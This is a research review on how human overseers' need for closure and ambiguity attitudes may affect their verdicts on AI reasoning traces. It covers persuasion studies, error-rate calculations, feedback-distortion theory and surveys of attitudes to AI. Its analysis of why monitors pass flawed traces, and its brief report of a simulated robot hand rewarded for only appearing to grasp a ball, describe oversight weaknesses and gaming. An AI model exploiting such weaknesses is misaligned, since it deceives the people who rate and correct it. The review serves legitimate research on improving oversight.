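Need for closure is the desire for any answer, rather than a particular one. An employee who hopes their company's model will pass a safety test might read the evidence patiently, looking for a reason to approve it. A need for closure questionnaire would not measure that motive.

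Low scores have drawbacks too, since some people actively avoid reaching a conclusion. Such an overseer might keep rereading a trace while the system continues to run. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, note that people low in need for closure may be more receptive to nuance but less comfortable and less consistent when making decisions.

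### Conditions that change the need

Need for closure also varies within a person from one situation to the next. Noise, time pressure and mental fatigue raise it, and Kruglanski adds alcohol to the list in *The Need for Closure*. These conditions all make thinking harder, which makes an early answer more attractive. Dull tasks can also raise need for closure.

Being accountable to others lowers need for closure, according to the studies Stark and Milyavsky cite. Fear of being wrong can also counteract its usual effects. In *Self-image threat decreases stereotyping*, Kossowska, Bukowski and colleagues threatened participants' self-image by giving some of them negative feedback and asking others to imagine having acted immorally. Among these participants, those high in need for closure relied less on stereotypes about an outgroup member than those low in it. The researchers attributed the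 effect to a fear of making mistakes.

Many conditions that raise need for closure are common in oversight work. Raters may have quotas, and monitors may spend hours on material in which almost nothing happens. If these conditions push everyone towards quick answers, a questionnaire completed in a quiet room may predict little about a rater's verdicts at the end of a shift. A difference between two companies' raters could likewise come from their deadlines.

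Experimenters often use noise or a ticking clock to induce a need for closure instead of measuring it as a trait, because they can assign people to these conditions at random and so establish cause and effect. But noise and time pressure also make it harder to think, so a hurried participant who makes a mistake may have wanted an answer badly or just run out of time. Experiments that only induce the need are therefore weaker evidence about the trait than studies that measure it. *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008) both measured and induced the need, and found that people's effort depended on the combination of need for closure and task difficulty.

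### Persuasion with and without prior information

The experiments most relevant to unfamiliar reasoning are three on persuasion by Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993). People high in need for closure resisted persuasion when they had prior information about the issue, but were easier to persuade than others when they had none. *Motivated Resistance and Openness to Persuasion in the Presence or Absence of Prior Information* explains the difference by the two phases. Someone who already has an answer is freezing and treats a counterargument as a threat to it, while someone without an answer is still seizing and welcomes an argument that provides one.

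Strojny and colleagues describe a similar experiment that Webster and Kruglanski published in 1994. Participants discussed a court verdict with an experimenter's assistant who always disagreed with them. Only some had first read a legal opinion that set out both sides' arguments. Among those who had read it, people high in need for closure were more confident and harder to persuade than people who preferred to avoid closure. Among those who had not, the result was reversed.

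An AI's reasoning trace resembles the assistant's argument because both present a case for a conclusion. A rater who cannot follow the steps and has no view of their own is like the participants who had not read the legal opinion, so a high need for closure should make that rater quicker to accept the model's conclusion. A specialist who already has firm views on how to solve such problems is more like the participants who had read it, so the same trait should make the specialist more resistant to a strange solution, even a correct one.

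If this is right, a study that mixed novices and specialists could miss the effect. Suppose need for closure correlated +.30 with accepting AI answers among novices and −.30 among specialists. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the overall correlation would be close to zero. Researchers would have to measure what each overseer knew beforehand and analyse the groups separately.

The jury experiments can only suggest this pattern. The persuader was a person arguing face to face, which adds social pressure that a written trace lacks. The researchers also measured whether people changed their minds, but they couldn't score those changes as right or wrong because a court case with good arguments on both sides has no known answer. A person who is easy to persuade will do well if the model is usually right and badly if it is usually wrong.

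### When people who want closure work harder

Experiments have found many exceptions to the simplest reading of the theory, that people high in need for closure always think less. *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024) reviews these exceptions. In an earlier chapter on the theory, Kruglanski and Webster state that seizing and freezing imply, at a minimum, less information processing.

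Roets and Van Hiel asked people to work out the rule behind a set of figures or to recognise digits that were hard to see. Participants high in need for closure asked to see the material more often than others did, and their skin conductance rose, a sign of arousal. Viola and colleagues (2015) showed participants moving dots and asked which way most were going. Those high in need for closure took longer to decide, especially when correct answers earned money. Their slower decisions count against the idea that they simply settle for less evidence.

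Research on shopping has found similar results. People high in need for closure looked for less information about a product than others did only when they already knew the product and had an opinion about it. When choosing between two unknown brands, they looked for more.

For designers of oversight tools, the most useful of these studies are a series by Sankaran and colleagues (2017). Participants could solve up to 25 reasoning problems, earning points for each. After six, they could press a button to say they had achieved their goal and wanted to stop. When the button was available, participants with a higher need for closure tended to put in less effort and score lower, but this disadvantage disappeared among those who considered the task important. In a later study without the button, participants with a higher need for closure tended to put in more effort and score much better.

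Kossowska and colleagues conclude that people high in need for closure want certainty and choose whichever method seems likely to provide it, even a laborious one. They work harder when:

- the task matters to them and they have good reason to think that careful work will settle the question, for example because there are clear rules to follow
- shortcuts are unavailable or leave them uncertain
- something has shaken their confidence in their usual ways of reaching an answer

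Unfamiliar AI reasoning could meet the second condition. A monitor who has never seen a similar trace has no ready category for it, and may keep reading because there is no other way to reach a judgment. But oversight software usually includes an obvious shortcut, a button that approves or rejects the item. If Sankaran and colleagues' results carry over, requiring the monitor to answer specific questions about the trace before the button appears could make a high need for closure an advantage instead of a weakness.

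Fatigue might reverse the pattern again. *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better* predicts that, when choosing what to find out next, people high in need for closure will prefer information that conflicts with their expectations, but will prefer information that agrees with them when mentally exhausted. If so, a monitor high in need for closure could look for evidence against their own view in the morning, then for evidence that supports it once they are tired.

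The exceptions make the theory more realistic but also harder to test. If a high need for closure can lead to either more or less reading, almost any result will fit the theory unless researchers state beforehand which conditions apply. For a study of overseers, those conditions are whether participants have prior views, whether they have an easy way to finish, and how much they care about the result.

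### What stopping early does to errors

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how stopping early could affect an overseer's errors. However, the dot experiment showed that high scorers don't always stop early.

Suppose a rater begins undecided about whether a trace is sound or flawed, and each line shifts the odds a little. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of these odds. A value of 0 means that both verdicts are equally likely, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 3 means about 20 to 1. The rater stops and gives a verdict when the log-odds reach a fixed distance from zero in either direction. If the rater weighs each line correctly and no single line counts for much, then:

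error rate = 1 / (1 + e^threshold)

A rater who stops at log-odds of 1 is wrong about 27% of the time, and one who stops at 3 is wrong about 5% of the time. If each line moves the log-odds 0.01 towards the truth on average, the first rater reads about 46 lines before stopping and the second reads about 270.

The calculation can also include seizing on an early cue, which moves raters towards a verdict before they have examined any evidence. Suppose a trace's confident opening summary alone moves both raters 0.5 towards "sound".

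| | Stops at 1 | Stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces passed, no head start | 27% | 5% |
| Sound traces flagged, no head start | 27% | 5% |
| Flawed traces passed, with head start | 54% | 8% |
| Sound traces flagged, with head start | 10% | 3% |

The same first impression misleads the hasty rater far more than the patient one, who reads enough to correct most of it. The hasty rater now passes more than half of the flawed traces. If the opening looked bizarre instead of confident, and moved both raters 0.5 towards "flawed", the error rates would swap, and the hasty rater would flag 54% of sound traces and pass 10% of flawed ones.

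In this example, stopping early lowers the rater's sensitivity (d′), while a head start, or initial bias, mainly shifts their criterion (c). Without a head start, the hasty rater has a d′ of 1.23, compared with 3.34 for the patient rater, and both have a c of 0. The head start lowers the hasty rater's d′ only slightly, to 1.16, but moves their c to +0.69. Explaining the consequences of each kind of error might correct this shift, but it would not give the rater the information in the lines they never read.

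### Rival predictions for unfamiliar reasoning

The theory allows at least four predictions about how overseers high in need for closure will differ from their colleagues.

Overseers with a high need for closure might quickly accept a confident conclusion. People in the seizing phase want a clear final answer, and the persuasion experiments suggest that people without a view of their own are especially likely to accept one. These overseers would then rely too much on the AI's reasoning and pass more flawed traces.

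Overseers with a high need for closure might quickly reject unfamiliar steps instead of accepting them. Much of the need for closure scale measures a preference for order and predictability, and a reasoning trace that breaks the usual pattern conflicts with both. Calling the trace faulty ends the discomfort as effectively as accepting it would. This is underreliance, and specialists with firm ideas about proper method would be the most prone to it.

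Overseers may also make sense of a reasoning trace by reading human motives into it. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose in *On Seeing Human* that people attribute human qualities to nonhuman things more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they lack human company. They list need for closure among the traits that should strengthen the wish to understand. Reasoning traces encourage this because models often write in the first person and use phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". An overseer might decide that a model which repeats a calculation is anxious, or that one which switches topic is hiding something. Either explanation would resolve the overseer's uncertainty, but the two would probably lead to different verdicts.

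Finally, overseers with a high need for closure might read more carefully than others, as in the studies Kossowska and colleagues review. If so, they would catch more flaws and accept more work that is correct but unfamiliar.

Researchers could separate these predictions by building traces for the same set of problems and independently varying whether the reasoning is sound, whether the steps look ordinary and whether the conclusion sounds confident. They would measure participants' need for closure some weeks before the task, then record each participant's verdict, reading time and written reasons. The table shows what each account predicts for high scorers compared with low scorers.

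| Account | Strange but sound trace | Flawed trace with ordinary steps and a confident conclusion | Reading time | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a confident conclusion | Passed more often if the conclusion is confident | Passed more often | Shorter | The answer is clear |
| Rejecting strange steps | Flagged more often | Little difference | Shorter, ending near the first odd step | The method looks wrong |
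| Reading in human motives | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | Unclear | What the model wanted or felt |
| Reading more carefully | Passed more often | Flagged more often | Longer | Specific steps |

The strange but sound traces are the most informative, because high scorers would pass more of them if they tend to accept quickly and fewer if they tend to reject quickly. But more passes could come from more careful reading, so researchers would need the flawed traces to tell good judgement from leniency. Written reasons are weaker evidence than verdicts, since people often explain a decision with reasons that had little to do with it. Researchers could check the role of motives more directly by rewriting a trace without first-person language and seeing whether the high scorers' verdicts change.

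Freezing needs a separate test. Participants could give a provisional verdict halfway through a trace and then see decisive evidence against it. If high scorers freeze more strongly, they should change their verdicts less often than low scorers who gave the same provisional verdict. Comparing people who gave different provisional verdicts could make a difference in seizing look like a difference in freezing.

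### When a misreading becomes training data

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe mathematically how a rater's mistake distorts training data. They assume that a person values an AI's behaviour according to its features, such as whether a piece of code works. The true value of the behaviour depends on the features it has, but the person's feedback depends on the features they believe it has:

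true value = sum over features of (actual strength × value of the feature)

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × value of the feature)

A rater might, to use invented values, count working code as +3 and a security hole as −5. By those standards, code that works but contains a security hole should score −2. If the rater misses the hole, they give the code +3. The score is wrong because the rater didn't see the hole, even though their values are fine and they reported them honestly.

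Lang and Forré use a similar case to show how little the developer can learn from such feedback. An evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses the security hole in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes a hole is present, holes don't affect the scores. The scores are equally consistent with someone who hates holes and someone who likes them, so a system that tries to infer the evaluator's values could end up rewarding holes.

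The problem disappears if the evaluator also scores one piece of code in which they do notice a hole, provided the developer knows what the evaluator believed about each piece. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that a developer who knows these beliefs can work out the true values if every combination of features that can occur in the AI's behaviour is a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed they saw.

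In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A developer who knew about this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping, which the evaluators wanted, and avoid rewarding the pose that fooled them.

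Need for closure is one possible source of false beliefs. A rater who stops after a trace's opening summary will give feedback on the summary's version of events. If raters high in need for closure made this mistake regularly, developers could in principle correct for it in training instead of excluding those raters. To do so, developers would need to know fairly precisely what each rater believed, which a questionnaire score cannot show. Lang and Forré accept that knowing people's beliefs exactly is unrealistic, and suggest using large AI models to approximate them. Their work is theoretical, and they leave empirical testing to future research.

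### Investors and trusted authorities

Taking advice resembles accepting an AI's answer, and one experiment comes close to testing quick acceptance. In *The Effects of Need for Cognitive Closure and Advice Quality*, Yang and Li (2022) asked 145 Chinese students with no trading experience to predict the prices of 30 real stocks. For each stock, participants studied a price chart, made a prediction, saw an adviser's prediction, made a final prediction and learned the result. The adviser was right 80% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. To induce need for closure, the researchers showed half the participants a 15-second countdown. The other half had the same time limit but no visible clock.

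The usual measure of advice taking is how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final prediction − first prediction| / |advice − first prediction|

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. On this measure, neither the countdown nor the adviser's quality had a detectable effect, and the two did not interact (p = .58). Yang and Li then analysed a logarithmic version, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and found an interaction (p = .002). People with the countdown followed the poor adviser more than people without it did, while the two groups followed the good adviser about equally.

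The pattern is what quick acceptance predicts, but the evidence is weak. The interaction explained only about 0.2% of the variation and appeared on just one of the two measures. The analysis also treated about 4,350 predictions from 145 people as independent, which makes the p-value smaller than it should be. Yang and Li took the interaction itself as confirmation that the countdown had changed need for closure. They had no separate check, so the countdown might just have distracted participants.

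Participants rated the better adviser as more accurate whether or not they had seen the countdown clock. If the interaction is real, people under pressure knew which advice was worse and followed it anyway. In that case, asking overseers how much they trust a system may not reveal how they respond to its answers.

Sheveland (2012), in *A Source for All Seasons?*, studied which "epistemic authorities" people rely on, meaning sources whose word they accept as knowledge, such as a doctor or a parent. Sheveland expected people high in need for closure to prefer general authorities, who can answer questions on many subjects, over specialists. A single source for everything would spare them from deciding whom to ask.

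Across seven studies, the results were mixed. As predicted, people who scored high in need for closure had fewer authorities, and those they had were more general. They also liked general authorities more on an implicit measure, but not when asked directly. Contrary to the prediction, people high in need for closure relied more on specialists, whether they had scored high on a questionnaire or Sheveland had raised their need for closure experimentally.

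The original hypothesis suggests that overseers high in need for closure would rely heavily on a general-purpose chatbot, because it is about as general as a source can be. Sheveland's findings make it more likely that they would like the chatbot but turn to a specialised tool or a human expert for an answer. However, the participants were judging sources in general, not checking whether a particular answer was right.

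### Law students and financial auditors

Evidence from people doing professional judgement tasks is more relevant. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 students at twelve American law schools the 42-item need for closure scale, and then a 27-page file on a motorcycle accident in which the evidence was deliberately inconclusive. The researchers randomly assigned each student to represent the injured rider or the other driver, then asked what a judge would award and what settlement would be fair. Since everyone read the same file, a gap between the two sides' average answers would show the effect of the assigned role.

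Averaged over both questions, the rider's lawyers valued the case about $9,300 higher than the driver's lawyers did. The gap grew by about $14,300 for each additional point of need for closure on the six-point scale (p = .035). The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from $1,000 to $27,500, so the effect could be very small or quite large. Most students' scores were close together, so a more realistic comparison is one standard deviation (0.42 points), which corresponds to about $6,000. The result stayed the same when Stark and Milyavsky left out the scale's disputed decisiveness items.

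This is evidence of a bias towards the side a person is on, and many overseers also have a side. A company may ask one team to show that a model is ready for release and hire another to try to break it. If the finding carries over, a high need for closure would make the first team more lenient and the second more severe, even if both read the same traces. The direction of this shift in criterion would depend on the overseer's job, and the shift would be hard to detect in a study that gave all participants the same neutral instructions.

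Stark and Milyavsky also tested a remedy, in which half of the students first listed the weaknesses of their own case. Without this exercise, the two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by about $8,200, but with it the gap disappeared. The exercise had almost no effect on judgements of fairness, where the gap remained close to $16,000. The exercise might therefore help overseers more with factual questions, such as whether a step is valid, than with questions of value, such as whether a model's behaviour was acceptable.

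The exercise appeared to work about equally well for students high and low in need for closure (p = .63), and Stark and Milyavsky suggest that high scorers can consider the other side when prompted. Their data are too imprecise to establish this, because the confidence interval includes both the possibility that the exercise cancels the trait's whole effect on bias and the possibility that it more than doubles that effect.

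Financial auditors, like AI auditors, have to infer what happened from records that someone else produced. In *Auditors' Levels of Dispositional Need for Closure and Effects on Hypothesis Generation*, Bailey, Daily and Phillips (2011) found that experienced auditors higher in need for closure came up with fewer and worse hypotheses, but were more confident in the set they had.

The same tendency could matter a great deal with unfamiliar AI reasoning, because a strange passage in a trace can have several explanations, and an overseer who thinks of only one cannot test it against the others. Unlike the stock-market experiment, the auditor study measured need for closure as a trait in working professionals. But coming up with explanations is only one step towards a verdict, and the finding doesn't show whether people with a high need for closure would pass or flag more traces.

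Bailey and colleagues also found that professional auditors scored lower in need for closure than accounting students had in earlier research, and that scores fell further at each higher rank. Scores still varied considerably among senior staff. Daily (2002) had reported a similar pattern among auditors at the five largest accounting firms of the time, where higher rank and longer experience were both associated with lower scores. The relationship between need for closure and auditors' judgements of materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts) also differed by rank.

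Daily compared people at different stages of their careers and did not follow the same people over time, so the results don't establish that audit work teaches people to tolerate open questions. Senior auditors may have scored low on need for closure from the start, and either won promotion because of it or stayed while colleagues who disliked uncertainty left for other work. The firms may also have hired different kinds of people in earlier decades. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure auditors when they join and again years later, including those who have since left the profession.

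## Surveys of ambiguity tolerance and attitudes to AI

Several surveys have examined whether people who dislike ambiguity also dislike AI. Respondents never judged any AI output, so none of the surveys tests the rival predictions about unfamiliar reasoning. They can show only whether a trait is associated with a general attitude to AI, which might affect how readily an overseer flags a trace.

### Acceptance, fear and three attitudes to ambiguity

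Hitsuwari and Takano (2025) surveyed 554 people in Japan for *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity*. They measured attitudes to AI with the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), which gives separate scores for acceptance and fear. They measured attitudes to ambiguity with the three-part scale described earlier, which separates discomfort with ambiguity, absolutism (rigid, all-or-nothing thinking), and need for complexity and novelty.

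The survey introduced the Japanese version of the ATAI. Hitsuwari and Takano report that it was internally consistent and reliable on retest, and that its scores were related as expected to AI use, willingness to use AI and personality. But the scale has only two acceptance items and three fear items, so its scores may be imprecise. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* reports alphas of only .65 for acceptance and .66 for fear.

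The table shows how each score was related to acceptance and fear when the others were held constant.

| Predictor | Acceptance of AI | Fear of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort with ambiguity | not significant | 0.23 (p = .003) |
| Need for complexity and novelty | 0.11 (p = .044) | not significant |
| Absolutism | 0.21 (p = .003) | 0.32 (p < .001) |
| The other attitude to AI | −0.25 (p < .001) | −0.34 (p < .001) |
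| Variance explained | 10% | 13% |

These figures come from a supplement to the Hitsuwari and Takano preprint of February 2025. The abstract of the article published that September describes the same pattern but doesn't give the variance explained.

The last row overstates the role of ambiguity, because each model also included the other attitude to AI. People who fear AI tend to accept it less, whatever they think of ambiguity. The coefficients allow a rough correction. Multiplying −0.25 by −0.34 gives 0.085, the share of the variation left over after the ambiguity scores that acceptance and fear have in common. Then:

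variance explained by ambiguity scores alone = 1 − (1 − total variance explained) / (1 − 0.085)

This gives about 2% for acceptance and 5% for fear.

In their main analysis, a structural equation model, Hitsuwari and Takano found the same significant links, but they were stronger. This kind of model estimates the attitudes behind people's answers and removes some of the measurement error. Its coefficients imply that ambiguity attitudes explain about 11% of the variance in acceptance of AI and 16% in fear of it. Measurement error seems too small to explain the whole gap between the two analyses, especially for acceptance, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. Even on the higher estimates, people with the same attitudes to ambiguity differ widely in their attitudes to AI.

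### Why absolutism might go with both

People who were more accepting of AI tended to fear it less, yet people high in absolutism scored higher on both acceptance and fear. *Developing and Validating a Japanese Version of the Multidimensional Attitude toward Ambiguity* (Hitsuwari and Nomura, 2021), an earlier validation of the ambiguity scale, calls this factor "moral absolutism/splitting". Splitting means seeing things as entirely good or entirely bad, which suggests that absolutists might hold strong views about AI, some for it and some against.

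However, strong views in both directions are not enough to explain the result. Suppose moderate people score 5 out of 10 on both acceptance and fear. If half the absolutists score 9 on acceptance and 1 on fear, and the other half score the reverse, absolutists also average 5 on both, though their scores are more spread out. Both averages would rise only if the enthusiasts kept some of their fear and the opponents kept some of their acceptance. For example, if the enthusiasts scored 9 on acceptance and 5 on fear, and the opponents scored the reverse, both averages would be 7.

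Researchers could test for strong views by calculating the gap between each person's acceptance and fear scores, regardless of which is higher. If absolutists tend to take sides for or against AI, the gap should be larger among people who are more absolutist.

The result could also come from a habit of choosing extreme answers. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" on the absolutism items may do the same for statements about AI without thinking much about either. This habit would raise average scores for both acceptance and fear only if people favoured the "agree" end of the scale, since extreme answers split equally between the two ends would again cancel out. To test this explanation, researchers could add questions on unrelated subjects, such as food or sport, and count how often each person agrees and how often they choose an endpoint. If absolutism no longer predicted acceptance and fear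 after the researchers adjusted for these counts, the habit would be the better explanation. Pairs of opposite statements would also help, because someone who agrees both that AI worries them and that it doesn't is probably not reporting an opinion.

*AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* points out that someone can find AI useful and still fear its consequences. Psychologists call this ambivalence and, according to *Robocalypse?*, have linked it to putting off choices and processing information more systematically. An ambivalent overseer might therefore be slow but thorough. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* recommends asking people directly whether they feel torn, because a neutral answer on a scale from negative to positive can hide mixed feelings.

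### Need for closure and views of ChatGPT

Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) found little connection between need for closure and attitudes to AI in their survey, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* The main sample was 472 adults in Serbia, 72% of them women, with an average age of 25. The questionnaire covered need for closure, personality, right-wing authoritarianism, and positive and negative attitudes to AI. It also asked about views of ChatGPT as a personal assistant, a learning tool, a risk to people's thinking abilities and a danger to humanity. A short test measured knowledge of AI.

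Jovančević and colleagues expected people with a high need for closure to view AI and ChatGPT more negatively, but found no direct effect. They used a path model, which is a set of linked regressions. Their first version included every possible path and fitted the data poorly. They then allowed related predictors to correlate and removed paths that were not significant.

Only one result for need for closure remained significant. Among women, the interaction between need for closure and AI knowledge predicted seeing ChatGPT as a personal assistant (coefficient .084, p = .015). Women low in need for closure were more likely to see it this way if they knew less about AI, while knowledge made no difference among women high in need for closure. The coefficient for men was .041 and not significant, but the researchers did not test whether the coefficients for men and women differed.

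The result for women could easily be chance. A model with every possible path would have had 24 coefficients for need for closure, because it would have estimated a direct effect and an interaction with AI knowledge for each of six attitudes, in both men and women. At the 5% level, about one of the 24 would be significant even if none of the effects were real. Jovančević and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. A coefficient of .084 also corresponds to less than 1% of the variation.

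The missing direct effect is weak evidence too, because the survey used only five items from the short need for closure scale, with an alpha of .53. Jovančević and colleagues argue that a low alpha is normal for so few items and that the items correlate well enough (.18 on average). Even if they are right, measurement noise still weakens the observed correlations. If the true correlation between need for closure and seeing ChatGPT as an assistant were .20, the expected correlation in the survey would be about .14, by the attenuation formula given earlier. With roughly 340 women and 130 men, the survey would have detected a simple correlation of that size about 70% of the time among women and a third of the time among men.

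A second study compared 117 people in Serbia with 112 in Germany, and the final model for each country excluded need for closure. When the researchers split the German sample by gender, need for closure was a significant predictor among the women, but there were only 42 of them. The Serbian group scored higher in need for closure and was less positive about AI, but this does not show that one caused the other. The Serbian group also knew less about AI and was more authoritarian, and nobody had checked that the questionnaires worked the same way in both countries.

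The German results do contain a parallel to absolutism. More authoritarian people were more likely to see ChatGPT both as a useful learning tool and as a risk to people's thinking (coefficients of about .22 for each). Jovančević and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which authoritarianism correlated strongly with support for AI in surveillance but only slightly with support for it in self-driving cars. Absolutists might likewise have had different uses of AI in mind when they expressed acceptance and fear. Asking about each use separately would test this.

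### Discomfort with ambiguity and robots

Jovančević and colleagues based their prediction partly on research about robots. They cite *The personality of anthropomorphism* (2021) as finding that discomfort with ambiguity was associated with negative attitudes towards robots. The 2021 study examined whether need for cognition and need for closure affect how people see robots, including whether they attribute human characteristics to them.

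Other data on robots don't show the same dislike. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, people who were more uncomfortable with ambiguity were no more likely to rate robots as disturbing (r = −.05), and no other facet of need for closure was significantly related to that rating. People more uncomfortable with ambiguity were more likely to see robots as sociable (r = .35) and as having agency (r = .36), which includes qualities such as self-reliance. These correlations fit the idea that people who want closure make sense of a strange machine by treating it as somewhat human, but they don't show whether this makes them better or worse at judging its behaviour.

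*The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* comes a little closer to oversight because participants reacted to specific images. The "uncanny valley" is the eerie feeling that robots can cause when they look almost human. Two experiments, with 226 and 336 people, used images that blended robot and human features to test whether the strength of this feeling depended on need for structure, which is nearly the same trait as need for closure. It did in the second experiment, which varied human likeness in fine steps, but not in the first, which used only three levels. The evidence is therefore tentative, and reacting to an eerie face is very different from judging an unfamiliar argument.

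### When one questionnaire supplies both scores

In the Japanese and Serbian surveys, people rated statements about their own way of thinking and their attitudes to AI. Two such scores can be correlated simply because the same person gave both sets of ratings in the same way. This is called shared-method bias, and common causes include a habit of agreeing, the person's mood that day and a wish to seem consistent.

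Even a small bias can matter. If a habit of agreeing accounts for 10% of the variance in each of two scores, it adds about .10 to their correlation. The 2% of variance in acceptance estimated above corresponds to a correlation of only about .13.

The robot ratings may show this problem. Like people uncomfortable with ambiguity, people high in need for cognition gave robots higher ratings for agency (r = .45) and sociability (r = .32). This is odd because need for cognition and need for closure usually correlate negatively. Some people may give high ratings to most things, but these participants didn't give higher ratings for "disturbing", so this cannot be the whole explanation.

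A habit of agreeing also can't easily explain why discomfort with ambiguity predicted fear of AI but not acceptance, since it should have raised both. General anxiety is a more likely explanation. An anxious person might agree that unclear situations upset them and that AI frightens them, even if the two feelings have nothing else in common. Hitsuwari and Takano's regressions did not control for anxiety.

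Measuring the trait and the attitude some weeks apart would remove the effect of a passing mood, but not of stable habits such as agreeing with survey statements. Jovančević and colleagues used one measure that avoids the problem, a test of AI knowledge with right and wrong answers. People who scored higher on it had more positive attitudes to AI, with coefficients of .24 for men and .13 for women.

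### From attitudes to verdicts

Someone who fears what AI will do to society may still trust it to check a calculation, and an enthusiast may flag many reasoning traces because they know how often models fail. Yu (2026), in *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, surveyed 504 first-year students in China about a concern closer to an overseer's job, that AI output is unreliable. The survey measured this separately from concern about privacy and examined whether each was related to intolerance of uncertainty. However, people who worry about unreliable output may still be unable to spot it.

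Survey respondents may also differ from overseers. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* notes that people hold strong opinions about robots despite knowing little about them and rarely meeting one. A professional rater, however, may have read thousands of AI answers, and that experience could matter more than a general attitude. People who strongly fear AI may avoid such work, or seek it out to prevent harm. Either would make the range of attitudes among overseers differ from the general public's.

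Even if ambiguity attitudes affect overseers' verdicts, these surveys cannot show whether those attitudes change sensitivity or the criterion. Experiments are needed to test whether attitudes predict behaviour at all.

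## Experiments on thinking style and reliance on AI advice

In these experiments, researchers give participants AI advice they know to be right or wrong, so they can count how often each person accepts wrong advice (overreliance) or rejects correct advice (underreliance). Most of the experiments measured need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, and some also measured actively open-minded thinking. Neither is a good substitute for need for closure, which is only weakly related to need for cognition. The advice was much easier to understand than unfamiliar AI reasoning, since it concerned everyday matters such as meals, loans and essays.

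### Making people think before accepting advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or required pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether similar interruptions, known as cognitive forcing, would stop people from copying an AI's mistakes. In the experiment, 199 American online workers looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

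A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested removing the second-highest one, which was actually low in carbohydrates. The AI also listed possible replacements, with the carbohydrates each would save and how similar it would taste. In the two ordinary designs, participants saw this advice immediately. The three forcing designs worked differently:

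- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- Participants made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

When the AI was wrong, participants copied its choice of ingredient to remove 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People without AI advice found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy even with forcing. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57%, compared with 56%).

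Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median score on a four-item need for cognition questionnaire. They concluded that forcing helped the high scorers more. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong. The figures are adjusted averages, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

| | Low scorers, ordinary | Low scorers, forcing | High scorers, ordinary | High scorers, forcing |
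|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the AI | 50% | 37% | 77% | 57% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 38% | 39% | 16% | 15% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |

The evidence that high scorers benefit more is weak. Copying fell by 20 percentage points among high scorers and 13 points among low scorers, and only the first drop was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues report no test of whether the two drops differed. Their published statistics imply a standard error of about 11 points on the 7-point gap, so the true gap could be anywhere from 14 points in favour of low scorers to 28 points in favour of high scorers. On a stricter measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, high scorers gained 9 points and low scorers 3, but that gap could also be due to chance.

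Surprisingly, the table also shows that people who enjoy thinking (high scorers) copied wrong advice more often than those who don't (low scorers). But both groups found the right ingredient about equally often when the AI was wrong, because low scorers who didn't copy it usually picked another wrong ingredient. The averages imply that high scorers also followed the AI more often when it was right, choosing the correct ingredient for roughly 81–85% of those meals, compared with 50–57% for low scorers.

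One possible reason is that some low scorers were barely paying attention. Buçinca and colleagues had already removed 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and less extreme cases may have remained. An organisation that judged overseers only by how often they copy wrong advice could end up preferring people who answer carelessly.

Another weakness is that participants filled in the questionnaire after the first of two blocks of meals, so those who had just struggled with the task may have been less inclined to say they enjoy hard thinking. Measuring the trait beforehand would have avoided this.

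### Loan and job applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, expected people high in need for cognition to make better use of an AI's explanations, but found no evidence that they did. They asked 288 online participants to accept or reject eight loan applications. Most participants saw an AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%, and some also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was right on only five of the eight applications because the researchers deliberately included extra errors.

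Cau and Spano report in their preprint that high and low scorers' accuracy differed by 0.03 in log-odds (p = .78). With the published standard error of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.85 to 1.25. If low scorers were right 60% of the time, high scorers would be right between 56% and 65% of the time. The two groups found the task about equally difficult (p = .47).

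Low and high scorers both ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decision, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano had predicted that low scorers would rely more on the AI's prediction and high scorers more on the explanation. The AI's stated confidence in each case mattered far more than the trait. The odds that participants agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low.

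The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect of need for cognition. If people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a true correlation of .30 with the trait would produce a gap of only about 5 points between high and low scorers, which is at the edge of the confidence interval.

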